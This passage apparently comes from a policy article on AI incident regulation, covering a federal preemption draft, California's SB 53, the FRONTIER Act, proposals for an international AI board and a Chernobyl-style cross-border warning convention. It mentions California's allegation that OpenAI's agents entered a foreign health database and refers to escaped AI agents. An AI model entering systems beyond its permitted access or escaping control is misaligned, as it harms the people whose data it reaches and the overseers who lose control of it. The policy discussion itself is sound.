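The Great American draft could also replace California's precise rules with vaguer ones, which developers would not like. It targets laws specifically about AI model development, so general laws on nuisance and unfair competition would probably survive. A federal law could instead set a minimum and let states enforce it. The FRONTIER Act moves in this direction by allowing state attorneys general to choose to receive incident reports and to go to court if the federal government does not.

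No American law settles what happens when a model causes harm abroad. If OpenAI's agents entered a foreign health database, as California alleges, the affected country would want to know at once. SB 53 doesn't list foreign governments among the authorities that may receive reports, so a warning would have to go through the U.S. federal government.

The EU is again seeking a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, now that the November elections have weakened President Trump. Uuk cites a warning by the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that incidents like the July attack often cross borders and will probably recur. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009. That board coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them. A similar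 board for AI could compare incidents and recommend standards, but couldn't order any company to stop.

A narrower agreement on warnings would be easier to reach. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others quickly if a nuclear accident could spread radiation across borders. The Soviet Union signed it despite the Cold War, since a warning reveals little about how a reactor works. The United States and China could make the same promise about escaped AI agents and stolen models without opening their laboratories to each other. Each government would first need a law requiring its developers to report such events.
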